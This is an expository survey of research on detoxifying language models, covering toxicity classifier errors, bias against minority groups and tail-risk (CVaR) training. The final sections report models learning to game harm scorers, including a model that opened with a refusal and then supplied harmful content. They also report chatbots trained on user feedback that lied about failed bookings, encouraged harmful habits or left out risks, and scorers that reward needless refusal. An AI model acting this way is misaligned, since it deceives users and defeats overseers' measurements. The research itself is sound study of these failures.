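Much of the early research on harmful output from language models concerned toxicity, meaning insults, slurs, threats and similar language. Researchers used classifiers both to reduce toxicity and to measure the result, so their experiments show what happens to a classifier's mistakes when a model is adjusted to score well on it. One of the most detailed studies, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021), brought a model's toxicity scores close to zero on ordinary text and then had people rate the resulting output.

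The scores came from Perspective, a free classifier run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how confident the classifier is that a comment is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is.

### Three methods and two tail measures

The model had 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. It only continued the text it was given and was not a chat assistant. Welbl and colleagues tried three ways of making its continuations less toxic.

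The first method trained new models on C4 after removing the documents that Perspective scored above a toxicity threshold. A threshold of 0.2 left 85% of the documents, and a threshold of 0.05 left only 22%. The second method filtered outputs. The model wrote up to four continuations, and the system returned the first one that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring of the four if none did. This filter used a separate classifier, so that Perspective was not used both to select the outputs and to evaluate them. The third method, plug-and-play language models (PPLM), adjusted the model's internal activations at each word to favor text that a small toxicity classifier rated as harmless, while keeping the predictions close to the original ones.

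The evaluation used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 text openings from the web. For each opening, the model wrote 25 continuations and Perspective scored them. Expected Maximum Toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all openings. Probability of Toxicity is the share of openings with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5.

Expected Maximum Toxicity and Probability of Toxicity both measure the tail. Expected Maximum Toxicity averages the highest of 25 scores across openings. One score in 25 is 4%, so this is the average CVaR at α = 4%. Probability of Toxicity magnifies rare failures. If each continuation has a 1% chance of scoring above 0.5, then 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%, of openings produce at least one that does. The three methods lowered scores in general, which also lowered the tail, but none of them optimized CVaR or singled out the model's worst outputs for training.

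| Version of the model | Expected Maximum Toxicity, harmless openings | Probability of Toxicity, harmless openings | Expected Maximum Toxicity, toxic openings | Probability of Toxicity, toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Outputs filtered | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Generation steered | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
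| All three | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

### What human raters found

Welbl and colleagues then prepared 300 continuations from each version of the model, oversampling high-scoring ones, and had at least three people rate each. They reweighted the ratings to correct for this oversampling. Average human-rated toxicity fell after detoxification, largely in step with the average Perspective score, so the classifier was a reasonable guide to which methods worked best on average.

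Among continuations that still scored above 0.75 after detoxification, raters found far fewer toxic ones than the classifier's scores implied, and the gap widened as detoxification became stronger. After the strongest interventions, most of these continuations were false positives. The evidence is most limited for the combination of all three methods, which left only three samples in the highest score band.

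The paper prints seven high-scoring texts from a model with filtered training data and filtered outputs. They include apparent false alarms such as tasting notes for an ale (0.90) and an advertisement for double bass lessons (0.95). Five of the seven contain a word such as "spiciness", "spiciest" or "spiccato", whose first four letters spell an ethnic slur. The classifier may have scored these texts highly because of those letters.

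Perspective scores also became less reliable for ranking texts within the tail, and CVaR training relies on that ranking. For toxic openings, the rank correlation between human ratings and Perspective scores in the highest band was 0.65 for the original model and 0.13 for the model whose training data was filtered at 0.05. For harmless openings, the correlation went from −0.11 to −0.33, so texts with higher scores were, if anything, rated less toxic. These correlations are imprecise because they are based on a few dozen texts at most, so they show only that the ranking had become unreliable.

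False alarms came to make up most of the flagged text partly because detoxification removed real toxicity faster than it removed harmless text that the classifier flags. The same score also implies a lower probability of toxicity as toxicity becomes rarer. Welbl and colleagues treat Perspective's scores as calibrated probabilities, but Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a review of 241 papers, that Jigsaw normalized the scores on a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. On such data, a score of 0.75 means odds of three to one that a text is toxic. If only 10% of a model's outputs are toxic, the same score gives odds of 3 × 1/9, or a probability of 25%. If detoxification cuts the share to 1%, the probability falls to 3%.

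### Bias passed from classifier to model

Many of the outputs that still scored high mentioned minority groups. Among outputs scoring above 0.5, 4.1% of the original model's contained the word "gay", compared with 30.2% for the model whose training data was filtered at a threshold of 0.05. The share containing "muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

One of the researchers read 50 of the continuations that mentioned "gay" and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% unclear and 34% toxic. The share of flagged outputs with the word could have risen even if such outputs did not become more common. For example, if 1,000 flagged outputs include 41 with the word and filtering removes 90% of the others, the 41 make up 30% of what is left.

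Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, attribute the classifier's bias to its training data. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so words that name these groups are common in the toxic examples. Raters unfamiliar with African-American English also often misjudge it as toxic. A classifier trained on this data learns both associations, and a model detoxified with that classifier learns to avoid the same words and dialect.

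Welbl and colleagues measured this effect through the model's loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each word of a real text. A higher loss means worse predictions. Filtering the training data at 0.05 raised the loss to roughly that of an unfiltered model a third of the size. The loss rose by 34% on the documents most likely to be toxic, as one would expect of a model trained on hardly any such text, but it also rose by 7% on the least toxic ones. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of word prediction over long passages, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. But human raters found the outputs of all versions about equally grammatical and comprehensible.

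Filtering worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. The original model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering raised its loss more on those about female actors. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterward. Perspective scored 27.9% of tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of tweets in white-aligned English. Filtering also raised loss more on the tweets in African-American English, which the original model already predicted less well.

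A small rise in loss does not prove that a method is unbiased. Suppose an output filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε. It can then reduce the probability of any text by at most a factor of ε, so the loss per word on a text of n words rises by at most

ln(1/ε) / n.

With ε = 10⁻⁸ and n = 100, the limit is 0.18. A filter could therefore reject nearly every text that mentions a woman while raising the loss on those texts by at most 0.18, about as much as filtering the training data raised the loss on the least toxic documents.

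Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Steering with PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that named minority identities. They also tested GeDi, a method whose strength can be varied. Perplexity on African-American English was about three times that on white-aligned English for the original model, and almost 400 times at GeDi's strongest setting. Even so, crowdworkers rated the outputs of every method as less toxic than the original model's.

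The size of the bias depends on the classifier and the threshold. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied several filters to web pages and counted the mentions of named people each one removed. Perspective, with a threshold of 0.8, removed nearly equal shares of the mentions of Western men (0.11%) and Western women (0.13%). A classifier used to clean Dolma, another training corpus, removed 0.3% and 0.9% of the mentions of the same groups. The study covered only people with entries in a public database and trained no models on the filtered text. Still, it suggests that some of the harm in the DeepMind experiment came from its threshold of 0.05, far below the 0.7 to 0.9 that Welbl and colleagues describe as advisable for moderating content.

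### Further training on the remaining tail

A tail objective would avoid such a low fixed threshold, but there would always be a worst 1% to penalize, however harmless the outputs became. With all three methods in place, about 1% of harmless openings led to a continuation that scored above 0.5. If each of these openings produced only one, then one continuation in 2,500 scored above 0.5. At α = 1%, the tail would contain 25 of every 2,500 continuations, and 24 of them would score 0.5 or less. The flagged continuation would get the largest weight, but training would also penalize almost all of the others in the tail.

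The effect of this update on the model would depend on what the texts in the tail have in common. If many of them mention gay people, the update makes those texts less likely and probably makes the word "gay" rarer elsewhere too. Going by the researcher's sample of 50, this would remove some real toxicity along with a similar amount of harmless text. Removing either would lower the score, so the developer could not tell from the score how much of the improvement was real.

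This is a prediction, since Welbl and colleagues did not train on the remaining tail. They leave open whether lowering the scores further would reduce toxicity as judged by human raters or only add to the side effects. The results on minority groups make further side effects likely. It is harder to say whether toxicity would also fall, because a third of the texts in that sample were toxic.

After filtering at 0.05, Probability of Toxicity was still higher for prompts in African-American English (0.22) than for those in white-aligned English (0.14), but human raters found similar, low levels of toxicity in the continuations of both. The score could therefore mislead a developer into training further to correct a difference that the raters did not see.

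### Later work on classifiers and human judgment

Later studies often used the same classifier to filter training data and to evaluate language models. In their review, Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective for filtering and 61 that used it for evaluation. They argue that using the same tool for both hides its errors, because a model that has learned to avoid harmless mentions of a minority gets a good score for doing so.

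In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same open-source classifier, Detoxify, to help select training data and to grade the resulting models. They rewrote toxic training texts with a language model, used Detoxify to help choose among the rewrites, and trained models on the chosen ones. For GPT2-XL, Detoxify's Probability of Toxicity fell from 0.54 to 0.18. The outputs also became shorter on average, and some were empty. The researchers found no stock refusals, but they acknowledge that they lack a systematic human evaluation of how text quality changed.

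Degenerate text alone can produce a good safety score. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) edited the parameters of several models to stop them from answering harmful requests. Unsafe answers almost disappeared, but three of the models produced little except repeated words, which the safety classifier counted as safe. Another model, Qwen2-7B, gave safe answers under the same method without this breakdown. Dong and colleagues now count repetitive answers as failures, which is an easy correction but catches only this fault.

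Other results are more favourable to classifiers. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) evaluated detoxified models with a second classifier, built to detect implicit toxicity such as stereotyping. Under this classifier, Expected Maximum Toxicity fell from 0.55 to 0.40 after ordinary filtering of toxic training data, and to 0.25 with the paper's own method. The improvement therefore extended to implicit toxicity, although the second classifier may share some of the first one's biases.

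*When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?* (Park, 2026) offers the closest recent comparison with human judgment, though it studied rewriting rather than training. In it, 31 people compared two rewrites of each of 60 offensive texts, one that changed only the marked harmful words and one that could change the whole sentence. People preferred the free rewrite for 39 texts and the narrow one for 15. The count was 26 to 1 for the 30 milder texts but 13 to 14 for the 30 stronger ones. Two language-model judges also preferred the free rewrite overall, but their preferences hardly differed between mild and strong texts. The study is small, and nobody validated its division into mild and strong. Still, as in the DeepMind experiment, automatic scores matched human judgments on average but not for the more severe texts.

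Comparisons across years are also less reliable because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every change. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored the outputs of older detoxified models with a newer version and found that the ranking of methods could change. According to Hartmann and colleagues, rescoring RealToxicityPrompts cut the number of openings labelled toxic by 49%. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day, after which researchers can no longer rescore old outputs to check such results.

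## Do models trained on tail objectives also look safer to judges that did not train them?

The detoxification methods described above lowered toxicity scores in general. At least four research groups have since trained language models with objectives that focus on the worst-scored outputs. Each group's main evaluation used the same model that supplied its training signal. Two groups added a comparison by an independent judge, meaning a person or model that had no part in the training signal. Both used a language model, and none of the four groups had people rate the trained models' outputs.

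Using one scorer for both training and evaluation hides its errors, as Hartmann and colleagues argued about Perspective. Because a score is true harm plus an error, replacing one policy with another changes the average score by

change in true harm + change in average error.

Suppose that training lowers the scorer's average harm score by 0.40, of which 0.25 is a real reduction in harm and 0.15 comes from replies whose harm the scorer underrates. A judge whose errors are unrelated to the scorer's would show a reduction of about 0.25, and a judge that shares half of the new error would show about 0.33. Testing on new prompts with the same scorer would still overstate the reduction, because the scorer makes the same kinds of mistakes on them.

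### Risk-averse fine-tuning, step by step

Chaudhary and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, on three text-continuation tasks. It had to write positive continuations of IMDB film reviews, and non-toxic continuations of RealToxicityPrompts and of Wikipedia talk-page comments from a dataset that Jigsaw helped compile. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward for the film reviews, and a toxicity classifier supplied it for the other two tasks. Higher scores are better in all three.

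Training started from a version of GPT-2 that the researchers had already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text. In each iteration, the model continued 128 prompts, the classifier scored the continuations, and the algorithm updated the policy on only those with the lowest rewards. Under the gradual schedule mentioned earlier, the algorithm kept all 128 continuations for the first 30 iterations and then cut the number at a constant rate. For film reviews, with α = 40%, it reached 52 continuations at iteration 185 of 194. For Wikipedia comments, with α = 20%, it reached 26 at iteration 274 of 288. The policy trained at its final risk level for only the last 5% of each run, and for most of the run the objective was between the average and the tail.

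The update also differs from the CVaR gradient, which makes every conversation above the tail threshold less likely. Chaudhary and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO compares each continuation's reward with the prediction of a second network, the critic, and the implementation then shifts these differences so that they average zero. Some of the kept continuations score better than predicted, and the update makes them more likely even though they belong to the tail. This can be useful, because low-reward continuations often follow hostile prompts, and a mildly negative continuation of a hostile prompt may be an improvement. But it means the method works partly by selecting difficult prompts for training, and only approximately by minimizing CVaR.

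The table gives the average reward on the prompts that the classifier scored worst, with the standard deviation over three training runs. The baseline is ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which here uses the same classifiers as rewards but trains on the whole batch.

| Task | GPT-2 before training | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.61 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | −0.44 ± 0.51 |
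| Wikipedia comments | 0.35 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | 2.06 ± 0.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.66 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | 2.83 ± 0.05 |

The gains on the two toxicity tasks are about ten and five times their standard errors. The gain on film reviews looks the largest but is only about twice its standard error, which is weak evidence with three runs.

"Tail" has an unusual meaning in these results. For film reviews, the average covers continuations of all prompts that scored −2.5 or lower, whereas CVaR would average the model's own worst continuations. A policy could therefore do better on difficult prompts on average and still produce the same few terrible outputs.

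Tail training also raised the average reward over all prompts. On RealToxicityPrompts it was 4.58, against 4.29 for ordinary RLHF, and on film reviews with the larger model GPT-J it was 1.24 against 1.01, each from a single run. This is surprising because the method discards the best-scored continuations, and it happened possibly because the risk-averse policy moved further from its starting point. Both methods had the same target for drift, but the risk-averse one measured drift only on the continuations it kept.

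The perplexity results fit this explanation. Perplexity on real, positive film reviews rose from 44.3 with ordinary RLHF to 47.4 with the risk-averse version, so the model gave each word of those reviews about 6% less probability. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the increase to more aggressive adjustments. They also varied the risk level:

| α | Average reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.57 | 46.3 |
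| 30% | 1.74 | 47.5 |
| 20% | 1.76 | 48.6 |

Going from 30% to 20% raised perplexity about as much as going from 40% to 30%, but added only about a tenth as much reward. Perplexity on people's reviews doesn't show whether the model's own continuations make sense. The researchers checked that continuations stayed about as long and as varied as before, which rules out a policy that just repeats a word like "great".

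The printed examples suggest that the reward means different things on different tasks. One film-review prompt calls a movie awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continues that it "was fantastic and I loved", and the classifier's score rises from −2.99 to 0.69. The sentiment is now positive, but the review contradicts itself. A toxicity example is more convincing. After a prompt that begins an insult with "stupid, unthinking", the ordinary RLHF model adds "rancid, hateful, and racist", while the risk-averse model finishes the sentence with "decision" and asks someone to fix it. The researchers chose the two examples printed for each task, so the examples don't show how common either pattern is.

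The paper's appendix contains no ratings by people or by a second classifier, so no independent judge has confirmed any of the gains in the table. The toxicity gains may well be largely real, though. The appendix reports that the toxicity classifier has an area under the curve of 0.98 on the competition that also supplied the Wikipedia comments, which means it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one 98% of the time. That is a good result on comments that people wrote, but training the model changes the text that the classifier has to score.

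### How quantile weights produce CVaR

Safe RLHF is a natural alternative to tail training. It trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness, then maximizes the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) replaced the limit on the average with a comparison of whole cost distributions, and called their method Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD).

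RAD compares the trained policy with the starting model quantile by quantile. The quantile Q(q) is the cost that a share q of conversations do not exceed, so Q(0.5) is the median. RAD defines the improvement as

∫ w(q) × max(Q_start(q) − Q_trained(q), 0) dq,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and the weights w(q) average 1. Training maximizes the reward while keeping this improvement above a chosen minimum. If every weight is 1, all quantiles count equally. For CVaR, the weight is 1/(1 − α) for quantiles above α and zero below. In this notation α is a confidence level and not the share of conversations in the tail. Chittepu and colleagues set it to 0.9, so their CVaR covers the worst 10%.

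The ten conversations from the first section show that the weights produce CVaR. With a tail of 30%, the three worst scores were 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. After the worst score fell from 0.90 to 0.50, they were 0.50, 0.50 and 0.70, so the gaps between the two lists are 0, 0.20 and 0.20. Each conversation covers a tenth of the distribution and has weight 1/0.3, so the improvement is 0.40 × 0.1/0.3 ≈ 0.13, which matches the fall in CVaR from 0.70 to 0.57.

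RAD's improvement can also be larger than the fall in CVaR, because the formula includes quantiles that get better and leaves out those that get worse. Suppose the three worst costs change from 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 to 0.30, 0.70 and 1.10. The formula gives an improvement of 0.07, but CVaR is still 0.70 and the worst conversation has become more harmful. The guarantee that Chittepu and colleagues prove for CVaR therefore holds in full only if no quantile in the tail gets worse. They expect such worsening to approach zero as training converges.

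The way RAD estimates its gradient affects how much weight false alarms get. To simplify the computation, Chittepu and colleagues leave out a term for the density of costs around each quantile. As a result, a reply roughly gets a bonus for every tail quantile that its cost does not exceed. Replies below the threshold get the full bonus, and within the tail the bonus depends on a reply's rank. The CVaR gradient in the first section instead weights a reply by how far its score exceeds the threshold. Ranking limits the damage from a cost model's largest mistakes, because a harmless reply with an extremely high cost gets hardly more weight than the reply ranked just below it, but for the same reason a catastrophic reply gets hardly more weight than a bad one.

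### Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance against Safe RLHF

The experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, and BeaverTails, a dataset in which people compared replies separately for helpfulness and harmfulness. RAD and Safe RLHF used the same starting model, reward model, cost model and KL penalty. The researchers repeated each run with three random seeds.

On test prompts from BeaverTails, the cost model classed 55% of the starting model's replies as safe, compared with 93% of Safe RLHF's and 97% of those from RAD with CVaR weights. The share of unsafe replies fell from 7% with Safe RLHF to 3% with the CVaR variant, and it differed by less than a percentage point between seeds. The CVaR variant's average cost was worse than Safe RLHF's by 12.54 ± 2.80, while Safe RLHF improved on the starting model by 138.51. One would expect a worse average from an objective that ignores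 costs outside the worst 10%. The training reward model also scored the CVaR variant's replies as less helpful than Safe RLHF's.

Chittepu and colleagues tested the models on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that they had not used to train or choose the models. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini compare pairs of replies and pick the less harmful one. RAD with CVaR weights won 28.6% of its comparisons with Safe RLHF, tied 46.5% and lost 24.9%.

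The winning margin is only 3.7 percentage points, and it varied greatly between seeds. The standard deviation was 7.8 points for wins and 6.6 for losses, but only 2.1 for ties. Since the three shares add to 100%, runs with more wins must have had fewer losses, which puts the standard deviation of the margin at about 14 points. The result is compatible with a sizeable advantage, no advantage, or a disadvantage.

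RAD's other weightings put some weight on the tail and spread the rest over the other quantiles. The next table orders five variants by the share of their weight on the worst 10%. The margins are against Safe RLHF on HarmBench, with standard deviations calculated the same way.

| Weighting | Weight on the worst 10% | Safe by the cost model | Wins / ties / losses | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 92% | 38.0 / 22.2 / 39.8 | −1.8 ± 3 |
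| Linear | 19% | 94% | 34.2 / 37.0 / 28.9 | +5.3 ± 15 |
| Power | 27% | 96% | 30.4 / 48.9 / 20.7 | +9.7 ± 5 |
| Exponential | 27% | 96% | 28.0 / 52.2 / 19.9 | +8.1 ± 6 |
| CVaR | 100% | 97% | 28.6 / 46.5 / 24.9 | +3.7 ± 14 |

More weight on the tail always looks better according to the cost model, but the independent judge gives the clearest advantage to the two variants with moderate tail weights. This pattern would fit a pure tail objective that gains partly by exploiting the cost model's errors, but three seeds are too few to establish the pattern. Chittepu and colleagues also tested two other variants, and the best score among seven is likely to overstate how well that variant performs.

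The uniform row helps separate the effect of the tail weights from other differences between the methods. Safe RLHF uses a critic network and RAD does not, so RAD might have done better or worse for reasons unrelated to the tail. With uniform weights, RAD came out about level with Safe RLHF, which suggests that the power and exponential variants do better because they emphasize high costs.

The cost model and GPT-4o-mini also judged different prompts. A smaller advantage on HarmBench could mean that the cost model overstated the gain, or that the gain didn't carry over to more adversarial requests. Having GPT-4o-mini judge the BeaverTails replies as well could have distinguished these explanations. GPT-4o-mini's comparisons with the starting model are much clearer. The CVaR variant won 72.9% of them and lost 11.4%, while Safe RLHF won 68.1% and lost 11.5%. The independent judge's results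 therefore confirm that training against the cost model reduced harm, but they don't show whether CVaR reduced it more than a limit on the average did.

### One model for many risk levels

Each risk level normally requires training a separate model. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes the risk level α as an input along with the prompt, so a developer can change α after training. During training, the algorithm draws a risk level at random for each prompt, and a small network learns to predict the matching tail threshold, which serves as u in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula.

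Their tail consists of the worst α share of replies to each prompt, not the worst α share of all conversations. Suppose 99 of 100 prompts never lead to a harmful reply and one often does. A 1% tail over all conversations could come entirely from the dangerous prompt. If each prompt contributes its own worst 1%, 99% of the tail comes from harmless prompts. Those replies receive little weight when their scores barely differ, but any that the classifier wrongly scores as harmful receive more.

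The main experiments used Pythia-70M, which is even smaller than GPT-2, with five seeds. The film-review and toxicity tasks used the same classifiers as Chaudhary and colleagues, and a third task used a published cost model covering 19 categories of harm. The main results include no model trained on the ordinary average. The closest substitute is a model the researchers trained with Chaudhary and colleagues' method at α = 90%, which discards only the best tenth. The table compares it with a model trained at α = 10% and with the adjustable model, using the training scorers on the worst 20% of replies. Higher scores are better.

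| Task | Trained at α = 90% | Trained at α = 10% | Adjustable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm (negative cost) | 5.57 | 8.48 | 8.54 |
| Toxicity (negative probability) | −0.292 | −0.105 | −0.105 |
| Film reviews (probability of positive sentiment) | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

According to the training scorers, focusing on the tail during training considerably improves the replies there. On the harm task, it even helped on the worst 80% of replies, where the model trained at 10% scored 9.14 and the one trained at 90% scored 8.74.

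Liu and colleagues then had Gemma 4, an open model from Google with 31 billion parameters, rate replies for safety from 0 to 10. They converted the ratings into win rates against the adjustable model. The untrained model won none of its comparisons on the harm task and at most 2.4% on toxicity. Models trained separately for each risk level won between 52.5% and 56.4% on the harm task, so the adjustable model was slightly worse than they were.

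This check supports the claim that the trained models are safer than the untrained one, but it omits the model trained at α = 90%, so it doesn't test whether focusing on the tail helps. For film reviews, it also measures the wrong quality, because Gemma 4 rated safety while training had rewarded positive sentiment. Liu and colleagues note that their scorers are imperfect stand-ins for human judgment and that training against them may produce superficial improvements.

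### Searching for outputs to suppress

The first section described how few samples in a batch fall in the tail. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address a related problem, which is that training makes low-reward outputs rare and then seldom samples them, so it stops reducing their probability. Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model to produce such outputs on purpose. The second model learns to imitate a distribution in which each output's probability is proportional to

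π × exp(−b × reward),

where π is the probability under the current policy and b controls how strongly low rewards count. If b is 0.5, an output whose reward is 10 points lower gets about 150 times as much extra weight. The factor π keeps the search on outputs that the policy might actually produce. RePULSe then lowers the policy's probability of the outputs it finds, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the average reward continues alongside. The objective isn't CVaR, but it gives extra weight to the worst-scored outputs.

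In a toy experiment, Zhao and colleagues included a check that didn't depend on the reward. They trained a small model to complete "This man is a" with two tokens, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then calculated the exact total probability of bad outputs, meaning those with a token from a hand-made list of mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept lowering it and ended much lower, with about the same average reward. This shows that RePULSe can suppress rare bad outputs by a standard other than the classifier's score. However, a list of swear words covers only the most obvious toxicity, which a classifier is least likely to miss.

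The larger experiments used models with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, trained on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. An output counted as bad if the training reward model scored it below −5 for the smaller model or −7 for the larger one. With the same number of samples and half as many policy updates, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average reward and the share of bad outputs than ordinary reinforcement learning, particularly where that share was low. The researchers expect this advantage to depend on training for long enough. With weaker KL penalties, where training takes longer to converge, RePULSe fell far behind ordinary methods that had twice as many passes over the data.

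Zhao and colleagues chose the thresholds after reading outputs, so the thresholds rest partly on human judgment. Most outputs below the thresholds were egregiously bad, while nonsense and irrelevant text tended to score low but still above them. The researchers read the outputs to check for false alarms, and they accept that such strict thresholds miss some undesirable outputs. They did not compare the trained models this way, and the mix of outputs below a fixed threshold can change with training, as it did when Welbl and colleagues detoxified their model.

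The thresholds apply only to the evaluation, not to the search during training. A model that learns to produce low-scored text will produce whatever the reward model scores low, including nonsense and false alarms. Suppressing sensible replies on sensitive subjects could do harm, though suppressing nonsense does not.

Zhao and colleagues also attacked the trained models with an algorithm that searches for a string of tokens that elicits a chosen bad reply when added to a prompt. An attack on a prompt counted as successful if any of 1,000 outputs scored below the threshold. RePULSe appeared to reduce the success rate, but the test covered only ten prompts and again relied on the reward model used in training.

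### Win rates and the missing human comparison

The win rates from GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 4 don't measure the tail, because a win rate counts every comparison once and ignores how large the difference is. A policy that fixed the worst reply in a hundred and left the others unchanged would win 1% of its comparisons with the old policy and tie the rest, even though it had removed most of the severe harm. A policy that made 60 of those replies slightly milder and one catastrophic could win 60%. The near tie between CVaR training and Safe RLHF is therefore weak evidence against a benefit in the tail, just as a clear win would have been weak evidence for one.

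Liu and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work, but they suggest a measurement that would fit the objective better. People would score several replies to each prompt, and the result would be the average over the worst-scored ones. Their errors would affect both which replies are selected and how bad those replies look, so a second group of raters would have to score the selected replies again.

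None of the four studies used human raters to compare average and tail training. Chaudhary et al. and Zhao et al. compared the two using the same scorers that had supplied the training rewards. Only Chittepu et al. used an independent judge, and the results favored some tail weightings more clearly than they favored CVaR.

A human test of the largest claimed differences would not need many ratings. If 7% of the Safe RLHF model's replies and 3% of the CVaR-trained model's replies are unsafe, as the cost model indicated, about 460 rated replies per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, provided the raters are reliable. Rare harm would require far more ratings, with about 47,000 per model needed to detect a fall from one severe case in 1,000 replies to one in 2,000.

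## How can a model learn to satisfy the harm scorer without removing the harm?

Harmless, useful replies get low harm scores, but so do replies that reword the same harm so that the scorer rates it as safe, do a subtler harm that the scorer doesn't recognize, or refuse to help at all. Training reinforces all of these low-scoring replies, so what the policy learns depends largely on which ones it already tends to produce.

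### How training finds low-scoring replies

Suppose a user wants to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and the chatbot has four possible replies. The first two are equally harmful, but the scorer gives the second a lower harm score because it mentions a doctor.

| Reply | Harm score | Probability before | After training on the average | After training on the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourages the user to stop | 0.80 | 70% | under 1% | 0% |
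| Encourages it and adds a line about seeing a doctor | 0.20 | 20% | 31% | 67% |
| Refuses to discuss it | 0.05 | 9% | 62% | 30% |
| Explains the risks and helps prepare questions for a doctor | 0.05 | 1% | 7% | 3% |

The policy that minimizes the average harm score plus the KL penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(−score / β).

The fourth column uses β = 0.1. The refusal and the useful reply have the same score, so the refusal stays nine times as likely. For the last column, we assume that other conversations hold the tail threshold at 0.50 and that training removes the one reply above it. The other three replies count as equally harmless, so they keep their starting ratio of 20 to 9 to 1.

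In this example, the tail objective leaves more than twice as much harm as the average objective because it treats scores of 0.20 and 0.05 the same. This disadvantage may be temporary, because the threshold falls as training lowers the worst scores. Once the threshold drops below 0.20, the tail objective penalizes the second reply too. If the scorer had rated that reply at 0.05, neither objective would have penalized it relative to the useful one.

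The formula describes where training ends if it runs to completion. During training, the algorithm can reinforce only replies that it samples. Eight samples per prompt give a 53% chance of drawing at least one refusal but only an 8% chance of drawing the useful reply. The policy can therefore converge to refusing before it has sampled the useful reply very often.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) describes a real training run in which a model's replies changed on the surface in this way. The run used WildGuard, an open safety classifier, as the reward for an 8-billion-parameter chat model. According to a second judge, WildGuard confidently passed more harmful replies late in training than early on. Most of the replies behind the increase opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. A third judge rated few of them unsafe, so the size of the effect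 depends on which judge is used.

### Is "adversarial" the right word?

The model does not need to intend any of this. The training algorithm compares scores and adjusts parameters, and the policy does not need to represent the scorer. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of adversarial Goodhart does not fit this case well because it assumes an agent with its own goal.

The closest match is their cobra effect, in which the regulator's incentive changes what the agent pursues:

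new goal = original goal + regulator's measure.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same form. The penalty favours the starting model's behaviour, which takes the place of the original goal, and the harm score is the measure. In the cobra model, the agent changes some factor that was constant or unobserved when the regulator chose the measure. For a harm scorer, this factor could be tone. If nearly all the harmful texts in its training data were harsh, the scorer had little chance to learn that gentle texts can be harmful too.

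*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes a similar failure that doesn't require an agent to game the scorer deliberately, and calls it causal Goodhart. In its example, a reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality because informative answers tend to be long. Optimizing against this model produces longer answers that are no better. By this classification, a policy that becomes gentler in tone without becoming less harmful shows causal rather than adversarial Goodhart.

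The broader use of "adversarial" is still reasonable, because the policy moves toward the scorer's mistakes much as a human opponent would. But the word can mislead developers into worrying only about models capable of strategy. Experiments suggest that small models, which lack that ability, also exploit scorers.

### Training on simulated thumbs up and thumbs down

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to please simulated users. The measure was therefore user satisfaction, not a harm score, but the experiments show in detail how a policy finds the weaknesses of whatever rates it. Most of them used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta that had already gone through safety training. They covered four settings:

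| Setting | Situation | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user wants to continue a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Approval | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | A user wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
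| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user tries it and has a good experience | To leave out the risks |
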